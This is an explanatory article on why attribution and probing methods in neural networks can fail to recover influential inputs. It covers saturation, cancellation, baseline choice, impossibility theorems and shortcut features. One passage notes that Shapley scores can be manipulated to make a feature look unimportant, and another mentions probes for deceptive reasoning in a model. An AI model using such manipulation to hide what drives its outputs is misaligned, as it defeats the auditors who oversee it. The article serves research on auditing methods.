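# Influential inputs that attribution and probing fail to recover in neural networks

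## What it means to miss an influential input

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a predicted next word. Its designers choose the layout and the training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, and nobody specifies which parts of an input should matter. Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards which parts do. Two of their most common tools are attribution, which scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output, and probing, which tests whether a small separate model can predict some property of the input from the network's internal activity.

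A word, a patch of pixels or the overall blur of an image can change a network's output even though attribution gives it a score of zero, a probe fails to detect it, or nobody tests for it. Psychologists study a loosely similar gap in people, whose perception depends partly on cues that they do not notice or cannot report. Showing that a method has missed an influential input requires evidence, independent of that method, that the input affects the output.

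### Influence as a difference between two runs

Intervention can show whether an input is influential. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, use the philosopher James Woodward's definition of a direct cause. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable stays fixed. This definition suits neural networks unusually well because anyone with access to a network can run it on an input, change one thing, run it again and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, whatever was changed was influential. For a language model that picks its words partly at random, the comparison is between the probabilities, not between two sampled answers.

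Changing one feature at a time is not enough. The function $f = \max(a, b)$ returns the larger of two numbers. At $a = b = 1$, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. A sentiment classifier could behave the same way on a review that calls a film both "dreadful" and "awful", where deleting either word alone leaves the verdict unchanged. It would be odd to conclude that the verdict depends on neither word, so influence has to cover groups of features as well as single ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an older framework, Quantitative Input Influence, that allows for both. Testing every group is impractical because $d$ features form $2^d$ groups.

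Holding the rest fixed also has a drawback when two features always occur together in the training data, because changing only one of them creates an input unlike anything in that data. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) raised this problem about tests that scramble pixels, where the output may drop merely because the picture has become unnatural. The pixels still count as influential under the definition, but the result may reflect how the network handles strange inputs more than how it handles ordinary ones.

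The intervention here changes the input the network receives, not what that input describes. Editing the income field in a loan application is a different experiment from giving the applicant a raise, which would also change their savings and debts. An attribution score does not predict the effect of the raise without further assumptions about how the data were generated. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing attribution with causal effects a major source of misreading in high-stakes uses.

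### Attribution and its baseline

An attribution method compresses all these possible experiments into one number per feature. Write the input as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and the output of interest as $f(x)$. The simplest candidate for the score of feature $i$ is the gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and nothing else does. Sundararajan and colleagues call it the natural analogue of a coefficient in a linear model. But the gradient is local, so it is zero where the function has levelled off, even if the output rose a lot before that point.

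Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up slopes along a whole path. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for absence, such as a black image or an all-zero vector for text:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ along that line, and the factor in front is how much feature $i$ changes along it. Software approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 calls to the network. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

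The Shapley value is older. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the joint payoff of a cooperative game among the players, and in attribution the features are the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $S$ any group that leaves out feature $i$. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in $S$ keep their real values and all the others take their baseline values. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

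The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the group $S$. The fraction, where $|S|$ is the size of the group, is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering. If the features are switched from their baseline to their real values one at a time, the score for $i$ is the change in output at its turn, averaged over all possible orders. These scores also satisfy completeness. The exact sum requires $2^d$ values of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so most software estimates it from samples.

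Both formulas depend heavily on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. Against the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both split the output of 1 equally between the two inputs. Against $(1, 0)$, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole 1 to $x_2$ and nothing to $x_1$, since $x_1$ already equals its baseline value. The network and its output are the same in both cases. Neither result is a mistake, and they differ only because the input is compared with a different baseline.

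### A case where the methods agree

For some functions, the choice of method barely matters. Let $f = 3a - 2b$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

- Direct intervention: setting $a$ to 0 takes the output from 1 to −2, so $a$ contributed 3. Setting $b$ to 0 takes it from 1 to 3, so $b$ contributed −2.
- Gradient: the slopes are 3 and −2 at every point.
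- Integrated Gradients: the average slopes are therefore 3 and −2 as well, and each feature travels a distance of 1.
- Shapley value: if $a$ switches on first, the output goes from 0 to 3. If it switches on after $b$, the output goes from −2 to 1. Either way $a$ adds 3, and the same sum for $b$ gives −2 in both orders.

The four methods agree because the function is linear, so the slopes never change and neither feature alters the effect of the other. The agreement also depends partly on the numbers chosen. At $a = 2$, the gradient for $a$ would still be 3 while the other three methods would give 6, because a gradient is a rate and the others are amounts.

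The methods disagree when the function is the product $ab$ instead of the sum. For the input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, the gradient and the single-feature intervention give each feature 1, while Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give each a half. All four methods still flag both features and differ only in the size of the attribution, so none has missed an influential input. The differences are large on real networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings).

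### What a probe measures

Attribution scores relate a network's inputs to its outputs, while probes examine the layers in between. As a network processes $x$, each layer $l$ produces a list of numbers, its activations, written $f_l(x)$. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formalises a set-up in which a researcher chooses a property $z$, such as whether a word is a noun, and gathers examples for which $z$ is known. The researcher then trains a small model $g$ to predict $z$ from $f_l(x)$, without changing the network. If $g$ does well on new examples, the layer carries information about $z$. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the version in which $g$ is linear, meaning that it takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a cut-off. Alain and Bengio found that the classes became steadily easier to separate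 linearly from one layer to the next.

An intervention shows whether the output changes when part of the input changes. An attribution score is a feature's share of the difference between the output and the baseline output. A probe's accuracy shows whether a particular kind of model, trained on particular data, can predict a property from a given set of activations. Only the intervention measures influence as defined above, but the other two are evidence about it, and sometimes good evidence.

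### Four kinds of miss, and the opposite error

A miss is a false negative, in which the method fails to recover an influential input. This can happen in at least four ways.

- The feature gets a score, and the score is zero. Gradients do this where the function is flat, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can do it too, in spite of completeness.
- The influence belongs to no feature on the list. A method that scores pixels has no entry for "the picture is blurred", and a method that scores words has none for their order. Every individual score may be reasonable.
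- A researcher trains a probe for the right property, and the probe cannot decode it although the output depends on it.
- Nobody thought to look. A probe needs labelled examples of its property, so somebody must already have suspected that the property matters.

The right fix for a missed input depends on why it was missed. A better baseline won't help an attribution method detect blur if the method doesn't assign blur a score, and a more powerful probe won't help if it was trained on the wrong property.

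Of the ways to miss an influential input, failing to look for it is probably the hardest to measure. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish research that proposes a set of concepts and searches the network for them from research that takes the network apart and then asks what the pieces do. They mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by using a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Probably few people would have put that on a list of candidates beforehand. They also cite image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Pixel attribution might have highlighted the fingers even if nobody suspected them, but someone would have had to think of fingers before building a probe for them. Taking the network apart removes the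 need for a list, though a person or a program still has to recognise what the pieces are. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, allow that some of the concepts a network uses have no natural human description.

The opposite error is a false alarm, in which a method reports something that the network does not use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might decode the word from the ripples, but nobody would infer that the pond represents the word. The experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), which included a simple artificial task, suggested that networks encode properties incidentally, so a probe's accuracy does not establish that the network uses the property. More flexible probes may extract more, so they should miss less but raise more false alarms. Barez and colleagues make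 the same point about a probe for deceptive reasoning, whose detections could be false alarms unless a targeted intervention rules that out.

Attribution can also credit inputs that have no influence. Some versions of the Shapley value define $v(S)$ as the average output over all data that match the features in $S$, instead of filling in baseline values. Suppose a network uses only $a$, and $b$ always equals $a$ in the data. Then $b$ predicts the output as well as $a$ does, so it gets half the credit for an output it cannot affect.

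### Why "unrepresented" needs care

After a probe fails, it is tempting to conclude that the network does not represent the property. For an influential input this cannot be literally true. In a feedforward network, where computation runs from layer to layer without loops, each layer depends only on the one before. If two inputs produced identical activations at some layer, everything after that layer would be identical too, including the output. So if a change in the input changes the output, it must also change the activations at every layer in between. (Where connections skip layers, the argument applies to all the values that cross a given point in the network, taken together.)

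An input's influence guarantees that changing it makes a difference between two runs, but not what form that difference takes. The same change may have quite a different effect in another example, and a probe needs a rule that works across many examples. A probe can fail even on a very small network. Suppose one layer consists of a single number, $3a - 2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. The four possible values are −2, 0, 1 and 3. A linear probe can read $a$ with one cut-off, because $a$ is 1 only at the values 1 and 3. But $b$ is 1 at −2 and 1, and 0 at 0 and 3, so no single cut-off separates the two cases. Yet changing $b$ always moves the number by 2, and a four-line lookup table would recover $b$ perfectly.

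Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish the senses of "representation" that cause the confusion. In the weakest sense, common in machine learning, any non-constant function of the data represents the data, so every influential input is represented. A stricter sense requires the information to be in a format that an assumed decoder can use. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but a linear decoder cannot extract it. When a decoder fails, the information may therefore still be present in another format. Calling an influential input "unrepresented" can only mean that it is not encoded in a form that a particular method can read, so the claim should name the method.

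A workable criterion combines decoding with intervention. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adopts this criterion from the philosopher Rosa Cao, among others. It counts a pattern of activity as a representation to the extent that researchers can consistently read the expected content from it and that altering it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. Both conditions are needed, because decodability alone would include activity that carries information without affecting behaviour, like the ripples on the pond, and causal effect alone would include any activity that disturbs the output, whatever it carries information about.

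Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, also requires that the system be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the need for this condition, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. The dispute makes little difference to misses, which depend on decoding and causal effect. The single number $3a - 2b$ is a fair test of the criterion. If we change it as a change in $b$ would, later computation changes as expected, so the causal half of the criterion is met. The number then represents $b$ if the decoder is the lookup table, but not if it is a linear probe.

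## How an attribution score can be zero for an input that matters

An input can influence a network's output and still get an attribution score of zero. The score combines experiments, some of which may raise the output while others lower it, and it may leave out the experiment that would have revealed the influence. Saturation, cancellation and an unsuitable baseline can each produce a zero score, even in functions with only one or two inputs.

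### Saturation

A function saturates when it reaches a ceiling and further increases in its inputs no longer change its output. For example, $f = \min(1, a + b)$ adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1. At $a = b = 1$ the sum is 2, so a small change in either input leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are 0. As with $\max(a, b)$, setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, while setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Gradients and single-input removal therefore both give each input a score of zero, even though the two inputs together determine the output.

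Integrated Gradients avoids the problem because it averages the gradient along a path from the baseline. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the inputs sum to $2\alpha$. The output has a slope of 1 in each input until $\alpha = 0.5$ and a slope of 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5 and each input changes by 1, so each scores 0.5. The Shapley value of each input is also 0.5, since whichever input changes from 0 to 1 first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing.

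Ordinary classifiers saturate too. Many convert a raw score into a probability with the logistic curve, whose slope at probability $p$ is $p(1 - p)$. The slope is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, so gradients nearly vanish for the most confident predictions. This shrinks every feature's gradient by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking, and it can be avoided by computing attributions for the raw score instead. Saturation inside the network is worse because it can flatten the response to some inputs and not others.

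The gradient in the example is correctly zero, because the output doesn't respond to small changes at $(1, 1)$. The zero gradient becomes a miss when someone takes it to mean that $a$ and $b$ don't matter.

### Cancellation

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can miss influential inputs that removing one input at a time would detect. The XNOR function outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1, and flipping either input changes it to 0, so both inputs are highly influential. But the output at the baseline $(0, 0)$ is also 1, so completeness requires the two scores to sum to $1 - 1 = 0$.

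The Shapley value of $a$ is zero because it averages two opposite effects. If $a$ switches on first, the inputs become unequal and the output falls by 1. If $a$ switches on after $b$, the inputs become equal again and the output rises by 1. The same calculation gives 0 for $b$.

Integrated Gradients depends on how the network fills in the values between the four corners. Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023), in *CAFE*, use a small network with two hidden units. A network of this kind can compute

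$$f = 1 - \max(0, a - b) - \max(0, b - a)$$

On the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the inputs stay equal, so both hidden units stay at 0 and the output stays at 1, which leaves no change to attribute. The line runs along a crease in the function, where the slope is undefined and software uses a conventional value. But the smooth function $1 - a - b + 2ab$, which has the same values at the corners, also gives zero attribution. Its slope in $a$ is $2b - 1$, which rises from −1 to 1 along the line and averages 0.

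Dejl and colleagues found that every method they compared on this network gave zeros. These methods included the RevealCancel rule of DeepLIFT, an attribution method that passes scores backwards through the layers. The rule is meant to expose inputs that offset each other. They also give the medical example of a network that might lower a patient's predicted risk of death because the patient's temperature is normal, but suppress that effect if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. The temperature and the drug could then both score zero, although a doctor would want to know that the drug had changed how the temperature affected the prediction.

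Dejl and colleagues' method, CAFE, gives each input two scores, one for effects that raise the output and one for effects that lower it. It multiplies the difference between the input and a reference input by the network's weights, and keeps separate totals for the positive and negative results. Where a unit is non-linear, CAFE considers how the unit responds over the whole range between those totals, not only at its actual input value. For XNOR at $(1, 1)$, they obtain +1 and −1 for each input, which add up to zero. Roughly, $a$ lowers the output by activating one hidden unit and raises it by suppressing the other, which $b$ would otherwise activate.

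CAFE also lets the user set how much to count effects that cancelled out before reaching the output. In another of Dejl and colleagues' small networks, one input's positive score is 0 at the lowest setting and 49.16 at the highest. They report that CAFE was the most accurate method on synthetic data with conflicting features and had the best overall fidelity on four benchmark datasets and a hospital mortality model.

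Interaction scores are another repair. For two inputs, the interaction is what they do together beyond the sum of what each does alone:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

For XNOR, the interaction is 2, while each input alone has an effect of −1. The Shapley value gives each input its own effect plus half of the interaction, so each input scores $-1 + 1 = 0$. Reporting the two individual effects and the interaction separately shows that both inputs matter. But the list can get long, because 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and some effects depend on three or more inputs.

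### Inputs that equal their baseline

Integrated Gradients gives a feature a score of zero whenever the feature's value equals its baseline value, no matter how the network uses the feature, as in the earlier example of the product $x_1 x_2$. The single-baseline Shapley value does the same.

Suppose a lender's network approves applicants with no missed payments and rejects everyone else, and the baseline is all zeros. For an approved applicant, the number of missed payments scores zero, although a single missed payment would have reversed the decision. Similarly, with a black image as the baseline, every black pixel scores zero, including the pixels of a black cat.

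An input that matters can score zero against one baseline but not another. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated data from $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, where $X_2$ averages 2, and trained a network on 2,000 examples. If the network has learned the formula, an example with $X_2 = 2$ scores 2 for that feature against a baseline of zeros, and 0 against a baseline of feature averages. Koenen and Wright argue that much of the well-known disagreement between attribution methods comes from such differences in what the methods measure, and less from differences in quality. Some methods set the baseline implicitly. Multiplying the gradient by the input, for example, compares the input with zero.

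One remedy is to average over many baselines, as methods such as expected gradients do. If 40% of the reference applicants have missed payments, the average output is 0.6 and the spotless record gets a score of 0.4. Averaging also works for XNOR. With all four corners as equally likely baselines, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each input 0.25.

Averaging doesn't fully remove the problem, because a feature with a linear effect still scores zero when its value equals its average, as $X_2 = 2$ does. Averaging over more comparisons also creates more chances for them to cancel.

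### Zero Shapley values when every possible input is a baseline

The most thorough averaging uses every possible input. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) studies this version on Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. It defines $v(S)$ as the average output over all inputs that match the input being explained on the features in $S$, weighted equally.

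One of their examples is a selector with inputs $s$, $b$ and $c$. If $s = 1$ the output is a copy of $b$, and if $s = 0$ it is a copy of $c$. At $(1, 1, 1)$ the output is 1. The Shapley value of $s$ combines four comparisons:

| Inputs already fixed at 1 | Average output before fixing $s$ | Average output after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| $b$ | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 | 1/6 |
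| $c$ | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/6 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is 0. The other inputs, $b$ and $c$, score 0.375 and 0.125, so only $s$ scores zero, even though it determines which of the other two affects the output.

Flipping $s$ alone at $(1, 1, 1)$ does not change the output, because the output switches from a copy of $b$ to a copy of $c$ and both are 1. Flipping $c$ alone does not change it either. Flipping both changes the output to 0, so the selector is influential, but only together with $c$.

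Huang and Marques-Silva capture this with a notion of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the others take. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. In the selector these sets are $\{s, b\}$ and $\{b, c\}$, so all three inputs are relevant. The relevant features are also exactly those that belong to some minimal group whose change can alter the output. For Boolean functions, relevance therefore closely matches the idea of an influential input that may act only as part of a group.

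*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such functions, in which a relevant feature scores zero, exist for every odd number of features from 3 up. The construction takes any non-constant Boolean function, makes a copy with its own separate features, and adds a selector that decides which copy produces the output. The input being explained gives both copies identical values and an output of 1. Whenever adding the selector to a group of features raises the average output, adding it to the mirror-image group, with the two copies swapped, lowers the average by the same amount. The two groups are the same size, so they carry equal weight, and the selector's contributions cancel to give a score of zero.

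The proof guarantees that at least $2^{2^{(n-1)/2}} - 2$ functions of $n$ features give a zero score to a relevant feature. For $n = 5$, that is 14 out of about 4.3 billion functions, but Huang and Marques-Silva describe the bound as loose. Their earlier exhaustive search of the 65,536 Boolean functions of four features found that 7,800 of them, or 11.9%, give a zero score to a relevant feature on at least one input. Across all pairs of a function and an input, the share is at most about 4%.

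They also trained decision trees on six public datasets with 6 to 10 features each. They found no relevant feature with a zero score, but some irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on 3.1% to 59.4% of inputs, depending on the dataset. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) predicts that using Shapley values in high-risk domains will inevitably lead people to overlook important features. That prediction goes beyond the evidence from these six datasets, at least for exact zeros in trained models.

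In the selector example, changing one input at a time would not reveal the miss. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents starker cases, in which the only relevant feature scores zero and all the irrelevant ones get nonzero scores. A function of two binary inputs shows how this can happen. Let the output be 1 when $a = 1$, regardless of $b$. When $a = 0$, let the output be 4 if $b = 0$ and 0 if $b = 1$. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1. Flipping $a$ changes it to 0, and flipping $b$ does nothing. The average output over all four input combinations is 1.5.

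- If $a$ comes first, fixing it moves the average from 1.5 to 1, a change of −0.5.
- If $a$ comes second, after $b$ has already moved the average to 0.5, fixing it brings the output up to 1, a change of +0.5.

So $a$ scores 0, while the same calculation for $b$ gives −0.5. Someone reading only the scores would wrongly pick $b$ as the more important input. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* extends the argument from tables of zeros and ones to a family of continuous models.

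A defender of Shapley values can reply that they were never guaranteed to detect relevance. One of the axioms behind them requires a feature without influence to score zero, but a feature that scores zero may still have influence. The zeros above are correct averages, whereas relevance is a strict yes-or-no criterion that treats a feature needed in one rare combination the same as one needed everywhere. That seems a fair defence of the mathematics, but anyone who reads a zero as evidence that the network ignores the feature can still miss an influence.

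In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) propose a new definition of attribution scores that they say overcomes the known flaws. They support it with preliminary experiments and give an efficient way to estimate the new scores. Computing such scores exactly is probably hard. Huang and Marques-Silva had pointed out that a score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features would also determine which features are relevant. For one broad class of Boolean circuits, determining relevance is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case, whereas ordinary Shapley values for the same circuits are quick to compute. They may be tractable there partly because they don't determine which features are relevant.

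### The impossibility theorem

All of these examples are functions built to make a point. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a result about every method that satisfies two conditions. The first is completeness, with the single baseline output replaced by the average output over a distribution $\mu$ of baselines, $\mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$. The second, linearity, applies to networks whose features don't interact, so that $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. It requires the score of feature $j$ to be what it would be if $f_j$ were the whole network. Integrated Gradients satisfies both conditions, and so does SHAP, the most widely used family of Shapley methods.

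The theorem treats reading an attribution as a statistical test of how the output depends on feature $j$ when its value moves by at most $\delta$ from $x_j$. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays flat, and the alternative that it rises. The person running the test sees only the attribution scores and uses a rule, which may be randomized, to decide between the two hypotheses.

Two numbers describe how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the least favourable network that fits the hypothesis. Flipping a coin without looking at the scores gives 0.5 for each, and always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Under two assumptions, no rule based on the scores can beat this trade-off:

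$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

One assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around $x_j$ and that the baseline puts some probability outside the interval of interest. An all-black baseline image usually does this for a bright pixel. The other assumption is that the class of possible networks contains functions that follow either hypothesis inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately sized networks with ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, can represent such functions. Purely linear models cannot, and for them the standard methods do recover how the output behaves.

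The proof exploits the network's freedom between the input and the baseline. If the features don't interact, linearity and completeness together fix the score:

$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f_j(X_j)]$$

The first term depends on the network's behaviour at the input. The second depends on its behaviour at the baseline points, some of which lie outside the interval, where neither hypothesis constrains the network's behaviour. Changing the function's slope there can give the score any value.

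For instance, let $x_j = 0$, let the interval run from −0.2 to 0.2, and let the baseline be the single point 1. Network A outputs 0 everywhere. Network B's output equals $x_j$ up to 0.2 and then declines linearly to 0 at the baseline. Both networks output 0 at the input and at the baseline, so the feature scores 0 in both, yet within the interval it affects only B's output. A rule that uses only the score must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability $h$ for both networks. Its specificity is therefore at most $1 - h$ and its sensitivity at most $h$, which gives the bound. A feature can also have a nonzero score without having any effect near the input. If A's output stayed flat inside the interval but dropped to −5 at the baseline, the feature would score 5.

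*The Explanation Game* describes a similar loophole in averaged Shapley values, where changing the model's outputs in regions irrelevant to the prediction can give the scores any value. Presumably a developer could use this to make a feature look unimportant.

This trick doesn't affect the gradient, which doesn't use a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for a small enough interval, the gradient can distinguish a nearly flat network from a clearly sloping one with perfect sensitivity and specificity. This is consistent with the saturation example, which involved a large change in two inputs. But completeness, the property that let Integrated Gradients handle saturation, makes that method less reliable for small changes.

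Bilodeau and colleagues cite work on clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, who concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The theorem gives reason to doubt this kind of inference, but it may not strictly cover this case, because a criterion is either applied or not, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect the theorem to extend only to features with more than a few values. The selector shows, however, that the inference can fail for on-off features as well.

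### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem describes a worst case, because it requires a rule to work for every network in the class, including ones that training would never produce. Classical significance tests have the same requirement, but someone with a single trained network may reasonably not care about it. Training also constrains the network wherever there are data, and many baselines come from the data. But this constraint is weaker than it seems for Shapley methods, because they combine features of the input with features of the baseline, and the combinations may resemble nothing in the training set.

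Bilodeau and colleagues respond with an average-case result for a simple family of functions, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For $n = 2$, the slope at the input is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average between 0.5 and 1, the attribution score is positive only when $a$ exceeds a threshold greater than 2. The score has the wrong sign when $a$ falls between 0.5 and that threshold, which happens at least 28% of the time. The family is artificial and the failures are wrong signs rather than zeros, but the result shows that failures need not be rare.

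Their experiments used eight real datasets. Five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three were sets of images (handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained 10 networks from different random starting points and drew 20 test examples. The classifiers' average accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%. To determine how a feature actually affected the output, they made 20 copies of an example, with that feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on them. They then tested whether they could tell from the attribution scores if raising the feature helped more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it.

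SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Bilodeau and colleagues plot true positives against false positives but give no summary number, so it is hard to say how much better than guessing the two methods did. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with a baseline of each feature's minimum. The gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better than chance on the tabular data, but none of the methods did on the image data.

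These experiments are good evidence that the theorem matters in practice, but two features of their design favour the pessimistic result. First, the ground truth was the network's behaviour near the input, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with a baseline that may be far away, so they were partly measuring something else. Second, the image features were single pixels, 10 per image, whose individual effects are probably tiny. Failing to rank those effects is less worrying than missing a whole object. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define their question precisely and then answer it by querying the network repeatedly.

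An evaluation can also make attribution look worse than it is. ROAR, an influential test from 2019, removes the highest-scoring features from a dataset, retrains the network and checks how far accuracy falls. Many popular methods did no better than random. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, a 2026 conference paper by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, traces part of that result to features with large negative scores. ROAR leaves these features in the dataset, and they often carry plenty of information about the correct class, which the retrained network learns to use.

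In one illustration with Integrated Gradients, Cai and colleagues reversed the ROAR test by keeping the highest-scoring features instead of removing them. The altered images looked much the same as under ROAR, but accuracy after retraining was more than 20% higher, so the method had identified useful pixels. This is compatible with the finding of Bilodeau and colleagues, who tested whether attribution can determine if one particular pixel matters, which is harder than finding a useful collection of pixels. Researchers can also check whether attribution finds what a network uses by planting a known signal in the training data.

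Redundant features complicate all such comparisons. Cai and colleagues note that an informative feature may get a low score because another feature carries the same information. If the network uses both, as in the saturation example, a low score can miss a real influence. If the network has learned to rely on only one of them, a zero for the other is correct, even if that other feature would have been useful.

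*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a second impossibility result, for features that are strongly correlated. Equally accurate models can rely on such features to different degrees, so no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. If one model relies more on the first of two features and another relies more on the second, a faithful ranking has to change between the models. In the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, the ratio between the scores of two correlated features can be infinite because one of the scores can be zero.

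DASH, the paper's partial remedy, averages attributions over an ensemble of models, and the variance of the result is inversely proportional to the number of models. However, DASH no longer ranks the features within a correlated group. It suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease. It is less useful for auditing a single deployed network, which may depend entirely on one feature that the average treats as interchangeable with the others in its group.

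## Influences that no single pixel or word carries

Attribution methods score a list of features, usually the pixels of an image or the tokens of a text (words or fragments of words). In the examples so far, every feature that wrongly scored zero was on that list, but some influences are not. If a network responds to a relation among many pixels, or to something that isn't in the picture, that influence has no entry of its own. The scores can still add up to the right total, so checking for completeness doesn't reveal that anything is missing.

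A property spread across many inputs causes this problem only when it can't be divided into a share for each input. A network that counts orange pixels responds to the whole image, but a count is a sum, so attribution can give each orange pixel an equal share of the credit.

### Background blur

Blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels, which are nearly equal in a blurred picture and often very different in a sharp one. A network could detect smoothness in two neighbouring pixels $a$ and $b$ by computing

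$$f = 1 - |a - b|$$

This is the same function as the XNOR network, and it produces the same zeros. Two grey pixels at 0.5 give an output of 1, but so do two black pixels, because a black image is perfectly smooth. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline therefore attributes zero to both grey pixels.

With a sharp-edged baseline such as $(0, 1)$, where the output is 0, the scores are no longer zero, and Integrated Gradients gives each grey pixel 0.5. But on a photograph with a blurred background, a heatmap of the scores would highlight the background, and a viewer could just as easily conclude that the network responds to grass or sky. The heatmap shows where the influential pixels are but not what they have in common, which here is blur.

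### A missing patch

A network can also make a mistake because of something the image lacks. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) fine-tuned ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to tell sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the sheep training images and left the test images unchanged. The network learned to treat the square as a sign of sheep, and then often labelled sheep without the square as cows.

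Bacha and George ran Grad-CAM on one of these mistakes. Grad-CAM is a popular method that highlights the regions whose internal activity supports a class, and here it mostly highlighted the sheep. A person debugging the network would probably conclude that something about this sheep looked like a cow, when an empty corner had caused the mistake.

Bacha and George looked for the cause in the training data instead. Let $L(z)$ be the network's error on an example $z$, and $\theta$ its internal weights. They measured how similarly a training example $z_i$ and a test example $z_j$ would push the weights:

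$$S(z_i, z_j) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_i),\ \nabla_\theta L(z_j)\big)$$

A high value of $S$ means that a small training step on one image would also reduce the error on the other. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels shows which parts of that image matter most for the link. The most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and maps of this gradient highlighted the square.

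This is a single illustration, but they also report that accuracy on sheep fell and the square's weight in the maps rose as they added the square to more of the sheep images. In a separate check on small photographs, they kept 20% of a training image's pixels, blanked out the rest and took one training step. The error on the linked test image fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the highest-scoring pixels, and rose by 0.083 when they kept random ones.

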